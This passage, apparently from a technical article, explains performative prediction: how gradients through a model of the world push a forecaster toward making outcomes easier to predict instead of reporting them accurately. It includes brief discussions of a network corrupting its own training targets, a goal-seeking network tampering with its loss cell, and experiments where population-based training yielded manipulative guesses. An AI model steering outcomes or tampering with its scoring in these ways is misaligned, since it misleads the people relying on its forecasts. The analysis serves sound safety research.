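# Training through a model of the world: differentiable simulators, learned world models and the incentive to steer outcomes

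## What a training gradient can see

Machine learning adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs score well on a chosen measure. The standard theory assumes that what a model predicts does not depend on the prediction. For example, a photograph of a cat shows a cat whatever label a classifier gives it. McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, in early work on scoring forecasters, and most later work on scoring rules has kept it, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025).

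Predictions about people often change the outcomes they predict. A traffic service that reports an empty road sends drivers there and fills it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts defeat themselves in this way, as *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave a partial answer. They showed that if the response function f, which maps a published forecast to an outcome, is continuous, at least one forecast comes true after publication. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that a model whose predictions affect outcomes can do well by fitting the world as it is, which they call learning, or by changing the world to make it easier to predict, which they call steering.

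Some training methods include a model of how the world responds in the calculation that adjusts the weights. This world model may be a physics simulator, a neural network trained on recorded experience, or an equation for how customers react to a price. Whether such a method pushes the system being trained towards steering outcomes depends on what its gradient contains.

### Loss, gradient and graph

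A loss is a number that measures how bad an output is. For example, suppose a model has two weights, w and b, and computes ŷ = w·x + b. With w = 3, b = 0 and an input x = 2, the output ŷ is 6. If the right answer, the label y, is 10, the squared error, (ŷ − y)², gives a loss of 16.

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes when that weight rises slightly and the others stay fixed. The chain rule finds it by multiplying the slopes of the steps between the weight and the loss. Here the loss changes by 2 × (6 − 10) = −8 per unit of ŷ, while ŷ changes by 2 per unit of w and by 1 per unit of b. The gradient is therefore −16 for w and −8 for b, so raising either weight slightly lowers the loss. Gradient descent multiplies each slope by a small step size and subtracts the result from the weight. With a step size of 0.05, w becomes 3.8,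 b becomes 0.4, the output rises to 8 and the loss drops to 4. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, repeats this on one example or small batch after another.

Backpropagation is the same arithmetic organised for large networks. It computes the −8 once, then works backwards from the loss, reusing each intermediate slope in the calculations upstream of it. As the textbook chapter *Automatic Differentiation* in Dive into Deep Learning explains, one backward pass gives the exact gradient whether a model has two weights or a billion, and it takes only a small multiple of the computation needed to run the model.

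To compute gradients, the software keeps a computation graph, which records which values the program computed from which others. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) works through the function ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂) at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5. The input x₁ affects the result by two routes, through the logarithm with slope 0.5 and through the product with slope 5. The chain rule adds these slopes to give 5.5. If a programmer replaces the product with the constant 10, the function's value at this point is still about 11.65, but the software returns a slope of 0.5 for x₁ and gives no error message about the missing route.

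A gradient covers the effects written into the graph as differentiable steps. It can miss an effect that happens outside the program, as when a reader acts on a forecast and the result comes back later as a new number in a data file. It can also miss some effects within the code. A line such as "send an alert if the forecast exceeds 0.5" selects which instructions run next, and Baydin and colleagues point out that automatic differentiation does not track operations of that kind, which do not themselves alter numeric values.

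A cruder way to find a slope is to nudge one weight, rerun everything and compare the losses. Baydin and colleagues reject this method for machine learning mainly because it takes too much computation, since a model with a million weights needs about a million reruns. But a rerun also registers every consequence of the nudge, including those nobody wrote down. The essay *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* illustrates the difference with row-hammering, a hardware exploit in which a program corrupts memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. A network might happen to corrupt the memory that holds its own training targets. Trial and error would reinforce and refine this behaviour, but backpropagation would not systematically reinforce it, because nobody differentiates through a memory fault.

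### One forecaster, trained three ways

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run. Depositors read the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. The paper supplies a response function for them:

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

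Three forecasts of a bank run, 10%, 60% and 90%, are fixed points, meaning that they are accurate once their own effect on depositors is counted. Suppose the loss is squared error, with the outcome recorded as 1 for a run and 0 for no run. A forecast of 0.1 then gives a loss of 0.81 if the run happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. The slope of the loss with respect to the forecast is −1.8 if there is a run, so training raises the forecast, and +0.2 if there isn't, so training lowers it.

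Suppose the newspaper trains its forecaster on an archive of past banks, and one in ten banks of the relevant kind failed. These outcomes are fixed labels, meaning training targets already on record that the model's outputs cannot change. At a forecast of 0.1, the slopes average 0.1 × (−1.8) + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0, so the weights don't change. The gradient includes the forecast's effect on its distance from the recorded answer. The forecast has no other effect on the loss, because it cannot affect those banks. Language models likewise learn to predict text that has already been written. Treutlein and Hudson observe in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that a system trained on historical data may acquire a good model of the world and yet never learn to optimize outcomes through its predictions, since doing so brings no benefit on data it cannot influence.

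When the newspaper trains on live events, it publishes p, depositors react, the bank survives or fails, and a clerk enters 1 or 0 in the training file. The forecast helped cause that outcome, but the program still receives the number as a constant. The graph has no arrow from forecast to outcome, so the gradient contains the same terms as it did with the archive. At a forecast of 0.1, the chance of a run is 10%, and the slopes again average zero. Oesterheld and colleagues show in general that the average gradient in live training equals the gradient computed with f(p) held fixed.

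Live training still changes the world, so the labels shift with the forecast. With small steps, and ignoring the noise of individual outcomes, a forecaster that starts at 50% under this response function falls to 10%, while one that starts at 70% rises to 90%. Both end up accurate, and the starting forecast determines which outcome each reaches. The second has helped to make a run very likely, although its weight updates never depended on whether causing a run would lower the loss. Oesterheld and colleagues offer live training as a theoretical model and warn that real learning may fail to converge.

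In the remaining variant, the newspaper's engineers write the depositors into the program. The code computes f(p), treats the result as the probability of a run, and calculates the expected loss from that. The forecast now affects the loss by two routes, like x₁ in the earlier example: directly, and through the depositors. At a forecast of 0.1, the direct route still contributes zero to the gradient. The slope of f there is 0.4, and the loss is 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.80 higher with a run than without one, so the route through the depositors contributes 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.32. Gradient descent therefore lowers the forecast even though it was accurate. It settles near 0.03, well below the true chance of a run at that forecast, which is about 0.082. The expected loss still falls from 0.090 to 0.078, because the lower forecast has calmed some depositors and a rarer event is easier to predict.

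The accuracy of this gradient depends on the equation for the depositors. If real depositors also watch one another and the equation omits this, the gradient won't include its effect.

The extra route is not a defect in itself. *Performative Prediction made practical*, an ICLR blog post, gives the example of a shop whose demand falls linearly as it raises its price. Retraining on recorded sales treats demand as fixed, and under that assumption a higher price always brings in more money. If the shop follows that gradient in small steps, with no cap on the price, the price climbs until expected demand is zero. To find the price that earns the most, the shop has to differentiate through its customers' reaction. The post does this by writing the reaction as a function that maps each data point as it would have been without deployment to the data point after deployment, then applying the chain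 rule.

### The stop-gradient

Programmers can also remove a route on purpose with a stop-gradient, an instruction to use a value as it stands but treat it as a constant when computing derivatives. The documentation for JAX, a Python library for numerical computing, gives a simple example. At x = 3, the function x² has the value 9 and the slope 6. Wrapping x in a stop-gradient leaves the value at 9 but makes the slope 0. TensorFlow provides the same operation as *tf.stop_gradient*.

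No mathematical function does what stop-gradient does in code, because a function that equals its input everywhere cannot also have zero slope everywhere. Treutlein and Hudson point this out and treat stop-gradient as a notational convention that still supports valid derivations.

In the bank example, a stop-gradient around f(p) changes the average slope at 0.1 from 0.32 back to 0. The program still computes and uses the depositors' reaction, but the weight updates no longer include the effect of p on that reaction. Recording a live outcome as a plain number has the same effect, even if nobody has written a stop-gradient into the code. This effect is easy to lose by accident, because an engineer who later replaces the clerk's file with a differentiable model of depositors may see the change only as a way to save time.

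### Incentive and optimization pressure

A model has an incentive to produce an output if that output would score better than its current one. It is under optimization pressure to do so if the update rule moves the weights towards that output. The forecaster trained on live events has an incentive to shade its forecast from 10% to 3%, since this would reduce its expected loss by more than a tenth, but its gradient creates no pressure to do so. The forecaster trained on the archive has neither the incentive nor the pressure. When depositors are included in the computation graph, the forecaster has both.

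*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) makes a finer distinction between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learner would come to adopt the behaviour at better than chance rates given enough capacity and training, and pursued if it actually does. The paper separates these cases with a small prediction problem in which a model guesses two random numbers. Each averages zero, so the best immediate guess is zero for both. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them removes all the randomness from the other at the next step, which lowers future loss. Models trained with plain SGD almost never learned to do this.

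The next experiment trained the same learner with population-based training, which runs many copies side by side and periodically overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The loss function was unchanged, but with large populations the learners now often made the manipulative guess. Selection among copies uses the losses that actually occurred, however they came about, and doesn't require differentiating through the world. So keeping the gradient from passing through the outcome removes one source of pressure to steer it, but the rest of the training procedure may supply another.

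People also disagree about how much the absence of pressure guarantees, since a trained network might do things for reasons its gradient never directly rewarded. The essay *Partial Agency* argues that ordinary supervised learning tends to weed out manipulation of later examples. A network that gives a worse answer now to make a later question easier is penalized for the worse answer. When the easier question arrives, the gradient strengthens whatever part of the network exploits it, which need not be the part that arranged it. The essay concedes that the same part could do both by chance, but calls that situation fragile. In the comments, Wei Dai worried that training could produce a network that itself pursues a goal, such as a low number in the memory cell that stores the loss, and that a capable enough network of that kind might tamper with the cell. Another commenter thought such an intricate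 goal was unlikely to arise. Neither side had experimental evidence.

It is easier to establish what the gradient rewards, since that follows from the computation graph and the update rule. An incentive to steer may exist wherever a model's outputs can change the outcomes later used to score it. When does that incentive become pressure on the weights?

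## The two parts of the gradient when an output changes the outcome

The incentive becomes pressure when the derivative that updates the weights includes the output's effect on the outcome. One forecast is enough to show what that effect adds. Suppose a rating agency publishes the probability p that a supplier will miss a delivery. Customers who see a high figure move their orders elsewhere, which puts the supplier under more strain, so the true probability rises with the forecast:

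f(p) = 0.28 + 0.3p

The supplier misses the delivery 28% of the time if the agency publishes 0% and 58% of the time if the agency publishes 100%. The loss is again squared error, so it is (1 − p)² if the supplier misses the delivery and p² if the supplier delivers.

### Splitting the derivative

The expected loss multiplies each error by its probability:

L(p) = f(p)·(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))·p²

The forecast appears both in the errors and in the probabilities. Differentiating with the product rule gives

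L′(p) = 2(p − f) + (1 − 2p)·f′

where f′ is the slope of the response function, here 0.3. The direct term, 2(p − f), is the slope of the loss with the supplier's behaviour held fixed. It is zero only when the forecast equals the true probability. The influence term, (1 − 2p)·f′, is the change in the true probability times the extra loss the agency suffers when the supplier misses the delivery. For any forecast below one half that extra loss is positive, so the agency gains by making a missed delivery rarer.

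Training on the direct term alone moves the forecast to 0.4, where the true probability is also 0.4 and the expected loss is 0.24. But the influence term at 0.4 is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so training on the full derivative keeps lowering the forecast. The forecast stops at 0.325, where the direct term is −0.105 and the influence term is +0.105. The true probability is then 0.3775, so the agency understates the risk by about five percentage points, yet its expected loss falls to 0.23775.

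The expected loss can be rearranged as (p − f)² + f(1 − f). The first term penalizes inaccuracy. The second penalizes unpredictability, which applies even to a perfectly accurate forecaster and is largest for an event with even odds. Moving the forecast from 0.4 to 0.325 raises the first term by about 0.0028 but lowers the second by about 0.0050, so the expected loss falls.

The same split applies to a model with many weights, θ, whose use changes the data it meets. Its expected loss on the data it brings about is its performative risk, PR(θ). If π(z; θ) is the probability density of a data point z once the model is in use, and ℓ(z; θ) is the loss on that point, then

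∇PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + ∫ ℓ(z; θ) ∇π(z; θ) dz

The direct term averages the slope of the loss over the current data. The influence term multiplies the change in how often each data point occurs by the loss on that point, then sums the results.

*The Decoupled Risk Landscape in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2025) separates the two parts by giving the loss two sets of weights, one for the model being scored and one for the model people respond to. It also considers institutions that exploit the separation, such as a bank that shows applicants one credit model and uses another. If the rating agency could publish 0% and submit a private forecast of 28% for scoring, its expected loss would fall to 0.2016, lower than with any single forecast. Scoring the agency on the figure it publishes limits how far it can distort that figure and still lower its expected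 loss.

A whole change of model can be split into learning and steering in a similar way. *Performative Power* (2022) and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write a new model's performative risk as its loss on the data that an existing model produces, plus the change in that loss when the data shift in response to the new model. *Performative Power* calls optimizing only the first part ex-ante optimization. When the agency moves from 0.4 to 0.325, its loss on the existing data rises by about 0.0056, and the shift in the data then lowers it by about 0.0079.

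A stronger response can make the distortion much larger. Let f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, for which the accurate forecast is still 0.4. The direct term is now p − 0.4 and the influence term is 0.5 − p. They add up to 0.1 at every forecast, so gradient descent lowers the agency's forecast of a missed delivery to zero, although the supplier then misses one delivery in five.

| Response function | Terms used in training | Forecast | True probability | Expected loss |
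|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 + 0.3p | Direct only | 0.400 | 0.4000 | 0.24000 |
| 0.28 + 0.3p | Direct and influence | 0.325 | 0.3775 | 0.23775 |
| 0.2 + 0.5p | Direct only | 0.400 | 0.4000 | 0.24000 |
| 0.2 + 0.5p | Direct and influence | 0.000 | 0.2000 | 0.20000 |

The zero arises partly because squared error has a maximum penalty of 1 for a confident mistake. Logarithmic loss, the kind used to train language models, has an unlimited penalty for calling something impossible that then happens. With the same response function, it leads to a forecast of about 18% for an event whose true probability is about 29%, which is less extreme but still 11 percentage points too low.

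### Inside or outside the expectation

A program that differentiates the loss after each outcome is drawn computes only the direct term, as in the newspaper's live training. Here the derivative for an outcome y is 2(p − y). Since y is 1 with probability f(p), the average derivative is 2(p − f(p)).

To get both terms, the program has to average the loss over the possible outcomes first and differentiate afterwards. In symbols, with outcomes drawn according to f(p),

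E[∇ℓ(p, y)] = 2(p − f)

∇E[ℓ(p, y)] = 2(p − f) + (1 − 2p)·f′

When the forecast cannot affect the outcome, f′ is zero and the order of the gradient and the expectation makes no difference, so standard treatments of machine learning swap the two freely. Treutlein and Hudson point out that the order affects the result of training when the forecast can affect the outcome. Training moves toward fixed points if the gradient is inside the expectation and toward performative optima if it is outside.

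Collecting more data doesn't restore the missing influence term, because a larger batch of outcomes only makes the estimate of 2(p − f) more precise. Recovering the term requires either a model of f or a different kind of estimator.

### Retraining until nothing changes

Organisations whose data drift usually respond by retraining. *Performative Prediction*, the 2020 paper by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, set up the theory of this practice and defines two possible end points. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is scored on the data that its own use produces. For a single probability scored by squared error, a forecast is stable exactly when it is a fixed point.

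The paper refers to retraining in full on the latest data as repeated risk minimization. In the delivery example, each round of retraining replaces p with f(p), because the best forecast for an event of known probability is that probability. Starting from 0.9, the forecasts move to 0.55, 0.445 and 0.4135, approaching 0.4, and the gap to 0.4 shrinks to 30% of its previous size each round.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way under conditions that involve three numbers:

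- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data distribution moves per unit of change in the weights. The paper measures the movement by earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other.
- γ is the least curvature of the loss as the weights change. A positive γ makes the loss strongly convex, a bowl with no flat directions.
- β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes when either the weights or the data change.

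If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. For the squared error used here, γ and β are both 2, so the condition reduces to f having a slope between −1 and 1. In the delivery example, ε is 0.3, which matches the 30% above.

Outside these conditions, retraining can continue forever without converging. If f(p) = 1 − p, a forecast of 0.3 makes the probability 0.7, retraining to 0.7 makes it 0.3, and the forecast keeps alternating between the two, although 0.5 would be accurate. There may also be no stable model. In one of the paper's examples, the event happens whenever the forecast is below one half and never happens otherwise. The true probability is then always 0 or 1, so any forecast in between is inaccurate. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are also inaccurate, because the event happens when the forecast is 0 and doesn't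 when it is 1.

If the loss lacks curvature, repeated retraining can fail to converge even when the model only weakly affects the outcome. The paper gives a model with a single weight θ between −1 and 1, loss βyθ and outcome y = εθ. Any positive θ makes y positive, so retraining moves θ to −1. This makes y negative, so the next retraining moves θ to +1, and θ keeps alternating however small ε is.

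Real systems rarely retrain to completion before each deployment. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) studies a model that takes one gradient step per data point and is redeployed after each one. This is ordinary online training, which uses only the direct term. Under similar assumptions, and if the world responds weakly enough to meet the same limit on ε, the model also converges to the stable point, and its expected squared distance from that point falls in proportion to one over the number of steps.

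Neural networks generally violate the convexity assumption. For smooth but non-convex losses, existing proofs guarantee only that training reaches a point where the direct term is small, according to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026). *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) gets a stronger result by assuming that the data respond to a network's predictions instead of its weights. The loss then needs to be convex only in the predictions, as squared error is.

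### How far apart the two end points are

The direct term is zero at a stable point. At an optimum, the direct and influence terms cancel, unless the optimum lies at the edge of the allowed range. Training on the direct term can therefore go past the optimum. In the first delivery example, a forecaster that starts at 0.2 climbs to 0.325, where its loss is lowest, and continues to 0.4, where the loss is slightly higher. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues plot a simulated example with a mixture of two bell curves, in which repeated gradient steps also go past the lowest-loss point and settle at the stable one.

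Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gap with a biased coin example, of which the delivery example is a special case. Let μ be the probability's distance from one half when the forecast is one half, here 0.07. The stable forecast is then μ/(1 − ε) = 0.1 from one half, and the optimal forecast is μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.175 from one half. The second distance grows without limit as ε approaches 0.5, which is why the forecast fell to zero under the steeper response.

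The paper also proves a general limit on the gap. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of change in the data, a stable model and an optimal one differ by at most 2Lε/γ. This allows a gap of 0.3 in the first delivery example, where the actual gap is 0.075, and 0.5 in the second, where it is 0.4. A bound of 0.5 is half the possible range, which is too loose to help someone who needs an accurate probability. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, stress the opposite worry, that a stable model can be far from the best available for a decision maker who wants low loss.

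Sometimes there is no gap, as in an example from Mendler-Dünner and colleagues where a traffic service's predicted journey times send drivers towards or away from a road. In their equation, the weather and the prediction fully determine the journey time. The stable predictor is always exactly right, so its loss is zero and steering cannot lower it. When the event being forecast is uncertain, there is always some unpredictability left to reduce.

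Optimal models are also harder to find than stable ones. To check that a model is stable, one can deploy it, retrain once and see whether it changes. Checking that it is optimal means comparing it with every alternative on the data that alternative would produce, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out. Gradient descent on the full derivative may not find the optimum, because the performative risk can be concave even when the loss is convex. If f(p) = 0.16 + 0.6p, for example, the expected loss is 0.16 + 0.28p − 0.2p², which is concave with its peak at p = 0.7. A forecaster that starts below 0.7 moves to 0, where the loss is 0.16. One that starts above 0.7 moves to 1, where the loss is 0.24, the same as at the accurate forecast of 0.4. Retraining on the direct term would have reached 0.4 from either start.

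### Scoring rules that reward honesty

Statisticians designed strictly proper scoring rules to reward honest forecasts. A scoring rule gives a forecaster S(p, y) points for forecast p and outcome y. It is strictly proper if, for any fixed true probability q, the forecast q alone maximizes the expected score. Squared error and logarithmic loss are both strictly proper once their signs are reversed. Neither guarantees an accurate forecast when the forecast changes q, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper rule can.

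Their argument starts from a known formula for the expected score of any proper rule:

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)·(q − p)

G(p) is the score for forecasting p when p is the true probability, and g is the slope of G. If the rule is strictly proper, G curves upwards everywhere. Under squared error, G(p) = −p(1 − p), so an accurate forecast of a near-certain event scores better than an accurate forecast of a coin toss.

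Suppose f(p) = p, so that every forecast is accurate. Because G curves upwards, any forecast strictly between 0 and 1 scores lower than some other forecast. For example, 0.4 scores lower than 0. Now suppose we tilt f slightly so that 0.4 becomes the only fixed point, as with f(p) = 0.04 + 0.9p. A forecast of 0 is no longer quite accurate, but a small tilt can lower its score only a little. Under squared error its loss is 0.04, compared with 0.24 for the accurate forecast of 0.4. The same construction works for every strictly proper rule and every fixed point strictly between 0 and 1.

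One might hope that such response functions are rare. Replacing q with f(p) and differentiating gives

g′(p)·(f − p) + g(p)·f′

At a fixed point the first part is zero, so an accurate forecast can be optimal only if g(p) or f′ is also zero there. For squared error, g is zero only at one half. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for a smooth response function drawn at random, under mild conditions on the distribution, the probability of such a coincidence is zero. Their result applies to forecasts strictly between 0 and 1 and doesn't indicate how large the error is.

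Simulations with squared error give a sense of how large these errors can be. With two outcomes and a linear response of slope 0.5, the worst error is 25 percentage points. The simulations with five outcomes used 1,000 random linear response functions, and the search for the best-scoring forecast finished within two minutes for 948 of them. In those cases, the average distance between the forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, roughly equivalent to moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. A quarter of the errors were below 0.042 and a quarter were above 0.138. Strong influence made errors larger, but the location of the fixed point mattered more. Because the response functions were random and not fitted to any real audience, these results show that sizeable errors are easy to produce, but not how common they would be in practice.

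If there are only two outcomes and the designer knows a limit on the slope of f, switching to a suitable proper scoring rule can keep the error below any chosen level. But the stakes under such a rule have to vary enormously across the range of probabilities. A human expert might lose millions of dollars for a mistake near two thirds and a few cents for the same mistake near one half, and a model trained this way may be much worse at forecasting where the stakes are low. With three or more outcomes, knowing a limit on the slope is not enough for any proper rule to make the error arbitrarily small.

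### Which fixed point, and whether it is a good one

A stop-gradient around f(p) removes the influence term, and with it the incentive to shift a forecast in order to change the outcome. Treutlein and Hudson describe the result as a game between two players, which could be two parts of one system. The predictor chooses p to score well against the world model's belief q, and the world model chooses q to match f(p), the probability it expects once p is public. Neither player can do better by changing only its own choice exactly when p = q = f(p), so the equilibria of the game are the fixed points of f. Repeated retraining corresponds to the players taking turns. If the predictor instead moves first and accounts for the world model's response, it chooses the performative optimum. In the first delivery example, simultaneous play ends at 0.4, while a predictor that plans ahead picks 0.325.

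The game can have several equilibria, and the stop-gradient doesn't determine which one training reaches. In the newspaper example, the starting forecast determined whether training ended at 10% or 90%. Training never settled at the third fixed point, 60%, because the response function's slope there is about 1.2, so any small error grows with each round of retraining. At 10% and 90% the slopes are 0.4 and 0.64, so nearby forecasts move closer to those points.

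Expected squared error is the same for these two endings, since an accurate forecast of 10% and an accurate forecast of 90% both have an expected loss of 0.09. The depositors would strongly prefer one ending, but the loss does not include that preference.

Restoring the influence term would not help them. In this example, a forecast of 100% has the lowest expected loss, 0.054. Publishing it raises the chance of a run to about 95%, which makes the outcome highly predictable. Gradient descent starting from 10% misses this optimum and stops near 3%, but it reaches the optimum if it starts from 90%.

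Treutlein and Hudson prefer fixed points to performative optima because people can base decisions on an accurate forecast, and because the system is not selecting among outcomes to serve its own goal. They concede that a system with a stop-gradient might still optimize outcomes to find a fixed point, and that this could have bad consequences. In their view, the safest predictors would forecast only what they cannot influence. Where that is impossible, accuracy helps most if someone has checked that there is only one fixed point and that it is acceptable, which requires knowing a lot about f.

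## Ways to compute the part that runs through the outcome

To estimate the influence term, a program has to compare the outcomes under one model with those a slightly different model would have caused. It can do this using an equation for the response, random variation in the model's outputs, deployments of slightly different models, or a response function fitted to earlier deployments.

### Differentiating the response

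Suppose the shop from the earlier pricing example charges a price θ and sells z = u − 2θ units a day, where u varies from day to day around an average of 12 and does not depend on the price. The shop wants high revenue, so its loss is −θz. Substituting the demand equation turns the loss into −θ(u − 2θ). The only random quantity left is u, and the price cannot affect u, so the program gets the same answer whether it averages first or differentiates first. It can therefore differentiate each day's loss separately:

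dℓ/dθ = −z + 2θ

The direct term is −z. The influence term, 2θ, is the slope of demand, −2, times the slope of the loss with respect to sales, −θ. On a day when u is 13 and the price is 4, the shop sells 5 units. The direct term is −5, which alone would raise the price, but the influence term is +8, so the update lowers it. On average, the two terms cancel at a price of 3, where the shop earns 18 a day. The direct term averages zero only at a price of 6, where average demand is zero.

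This is a pathwise gradient. In general, write the outcome as z = φ(u; θ), where φ is differentiable and the distribution of u does not depend on the weights. The chain rule then gives

∇PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[(∂φ/∂θ)ᵀ ∂ℓ/∂z]

Cyffers, Atif and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift*, derived this formula for models that change their own data. They call φ a push-forward because it maps the undisturbed distribution to the one that results from people's responses. The method requires φ and the slope of the loss with respect to the outcome, but not the distribution of u. If φ adds the same shift to every data point, the method doesn't need to recover u from the data either.

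In a long simulation, φ consists of many steps, and backpropagation multiplies the slopes of those steps together. If the outcome is someone's best choice, implicit differentiation can compute its slope.

The method fails when outcomes jump from one value to another. A delivery either arrives or doesn't, and a tiny change in the forecast almost never changes whether a particular simulated delivery arrives, so the slope for that draw is zero. The program has to average over both outcomes before differentiating, as the newspaper's code did for the bank run.

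### Randomizing the output

The rating agency can obtain the influence term with no equation for its customers if it randomizes its forecasts. Let π(a; θ) be the probability that a model with weights θ publishes forecast a, and let R(a) be the average loss after it does so, including the effect of anything the customers do. The expected loss is

J(θ) = Σ π(a; θ) R(a)

Customers see only the published figure, so R(a) does not depend on θ once a is given. Only π needs differentiating. Since the slope of π equals π times the slope of log π,

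∇J(θ) = Σ π(a; θ) R(a) ∇log π(a; θ) = E[loss × ∇log π(a; θ)]

To estimate this, the agency samples a forecast, publishes it, waits for the outcome, and multiplies the resulting loss by the slope of the forecast's log-probability. This is the score-function gradient, known in reinforcement learning as REINFORCE. It requires the probabilities of the program's own outputs, which are always available to the program, and the loss that followed.

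Suppose the agency publishes 30% with probability q and 40% otherwise, and training adjusts q. Under the first response function from the delivery example, f(p) = 0.28 + 0.3p, the accurate forecast is 40%, with an expected loss of 0.240. Publishing 30% lowers the true probability to 37% and gives an expected loss of 0.238. The gradient for q is −0.002, so training makes the agency publish the inaccurate forecast more often. If customers ignored the forecasts and the risk stayed at 40%, publishing 30% would have an expected loss of 0.250 and the gradient would be +0.010. The customers' response reverses the gradient's sign, even though the program contains no description of the customers.

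Training can therefore create pressure to steer outcomes even without differentiating through them. In the earlier example, the newspaper's live training lacked the influence term because it used the slope of the loss at each recorded outcome. A score-function update uses the loss itself as a weight. With randomized forecasts, it would push the forecaster towards outcomes that are easier to predict, using only the clerk's file of ones and zeros.

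In a second version of the formula, the randomness comes from the world. If p(z; θ) is the density of the data when the model with weights θ is in use, the influence term equals E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p(z; θ)]. This version does require knowing how the density depends on the weights, which is why Hikima and Takeda (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise*, rule it out when the response is unknown.

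### What a derivative adds

Sampling gives an estimate of the gradient that is right on average but very noisy. When q is one half, the true gradient is −0.002, but the agency's estimate from a single forecast lies somewhere between −0.72 and +0.98. It would take about 80,000 forecasts to reduce the standard error to the size of the gradient. Subtracting a constant baseline of 0.239 from every loss reduces the number of forecasts needed to about 23,000. The baseline doesn't change the average estimate, because the slopes of log π average to zero.

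With an equation for f, the agency can compute the gradient exactly from one evaluation. The gradient can also lead it to forecasts it has never published. An agency that only ever chooses between 30% and 40% cannot discover that 32.5% is better than both, but the slope of +0.06 at 40% already shows that a forecast slightly below 40% would be an improvement.

The same difference appears in large networks. A sampled loss changes every weight, but only to make the sampled output more or less likely. A pathwise gradient contains information about how to change the output, and after a single rollout, backpropagation uses it to compute which way to adjust each weight.

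Cyffers and colleagues calculated how much noisier the score-function estimator can be than the pathwise estimator. In their example, a model estimates the mean of d quantities under squared error. The quantities have independent Gaussian noise, and their mean shifts linearly with the model's estimate. Both estimators have the same average, but the score-function estimator's variance grows with d², while the pathwise estimator's does not depend on d. The ratios below come from their formulas and assume that the model's estimate is accurate. The score-function estimator uses the second version of the formula, with the density known.

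| Number of quantities | Score-function variance, relative to pathwise | With the best constant baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 42 | 6 |
| 100 | 2,652 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 251,502 | 501 |

Inaccurate estimates make the score-function figures even larger. But the ranking doesn't always hold. Cyffers and colleagues leave open whether it holds for other losses and distributions, and the pathwise gradient can be less reliable than the score-function gradient in physics simulators with collisions.

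### Deploying slightly different models

An organisation can vary the weights instead of the outputs by nudging each weight up and then down and comparing the average losses. This finite-difference method needs no equation for the response, but each nudge requires a real deployment instead of a rerun, so a model with n weights needs 2n deployments per update. If the nudge is too small, noise hides its effect, and if it is too large, the estimate misses curvature.

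A cheaper version changes all the weights at once along a random direction v of length one:

g = n · [L(θ + δv) − L(θ − δv)] / (2δ) · v

Hikima and Takeda compared how many observations these methods need to bring the gradient's size below a target ε. If the expected loss is smooth enough, their upper bound grows as n²/ε⁵ when the program averages over several random directions, and as n²·⁵/ε⁵ when it changes one weight at a time, where n is the number of weights. Doubling n therefore multiplies the first bound by four, and halving ε multiplies it by 32.

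Sampling in the weight space of a language model has worked in some experiments, although such bounds, taken literally, would rule it out. Evolution strategies add random noise to all the weights, score many noisy copies and move the weights towards the copies that scored well. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) used them to fine-tune models with billions of weights and obtained strong results on several benchmarks. According to *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), earlier work did supervised fine-tuning with only two evaluations per update, but training a language model from scratch this way requires large numbers of copies.

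Evolution strategies can also reward properties that ordinary training does not differentiate. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used them to train models for agreement between their answer to a question and their answer to a separate question about their own knowledge. Standard training processes the two questions as independent examples, so it supplies no gradient for agreement, whereas evolution strategies supply one by scoring whole copies of the model.

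These experiments evaluated their copies on computers. A bank that has to use each altered credit model on real applicants cannot try thousands of them per update. But it learns more from each deployment than a single loss. *Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) explains that the bank can calculate how any other model would score on the data it has already collected, which leaves only the shift in the data uncertain. An algorithm can use this to rule out whole regions of possible weights without deploying a model from them.

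### Learning the response from past deployments

Every round of retraining deploys a slightly different model, so a record of past rounds already contains some evidence about the response. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, built the first gradient method on this idea, called performative gradient descent, or PerfGD. It makes a few ordinary updates with the direct term to build up a history. After each deployment it estimates a summary of the data, such as average demand μ. It then fits a linear relation between recent changes in the weights and recent changes in μ, which gives an estimate of the slope dμ/dθ. For Gaussian data with covariance Σ, the influence term is

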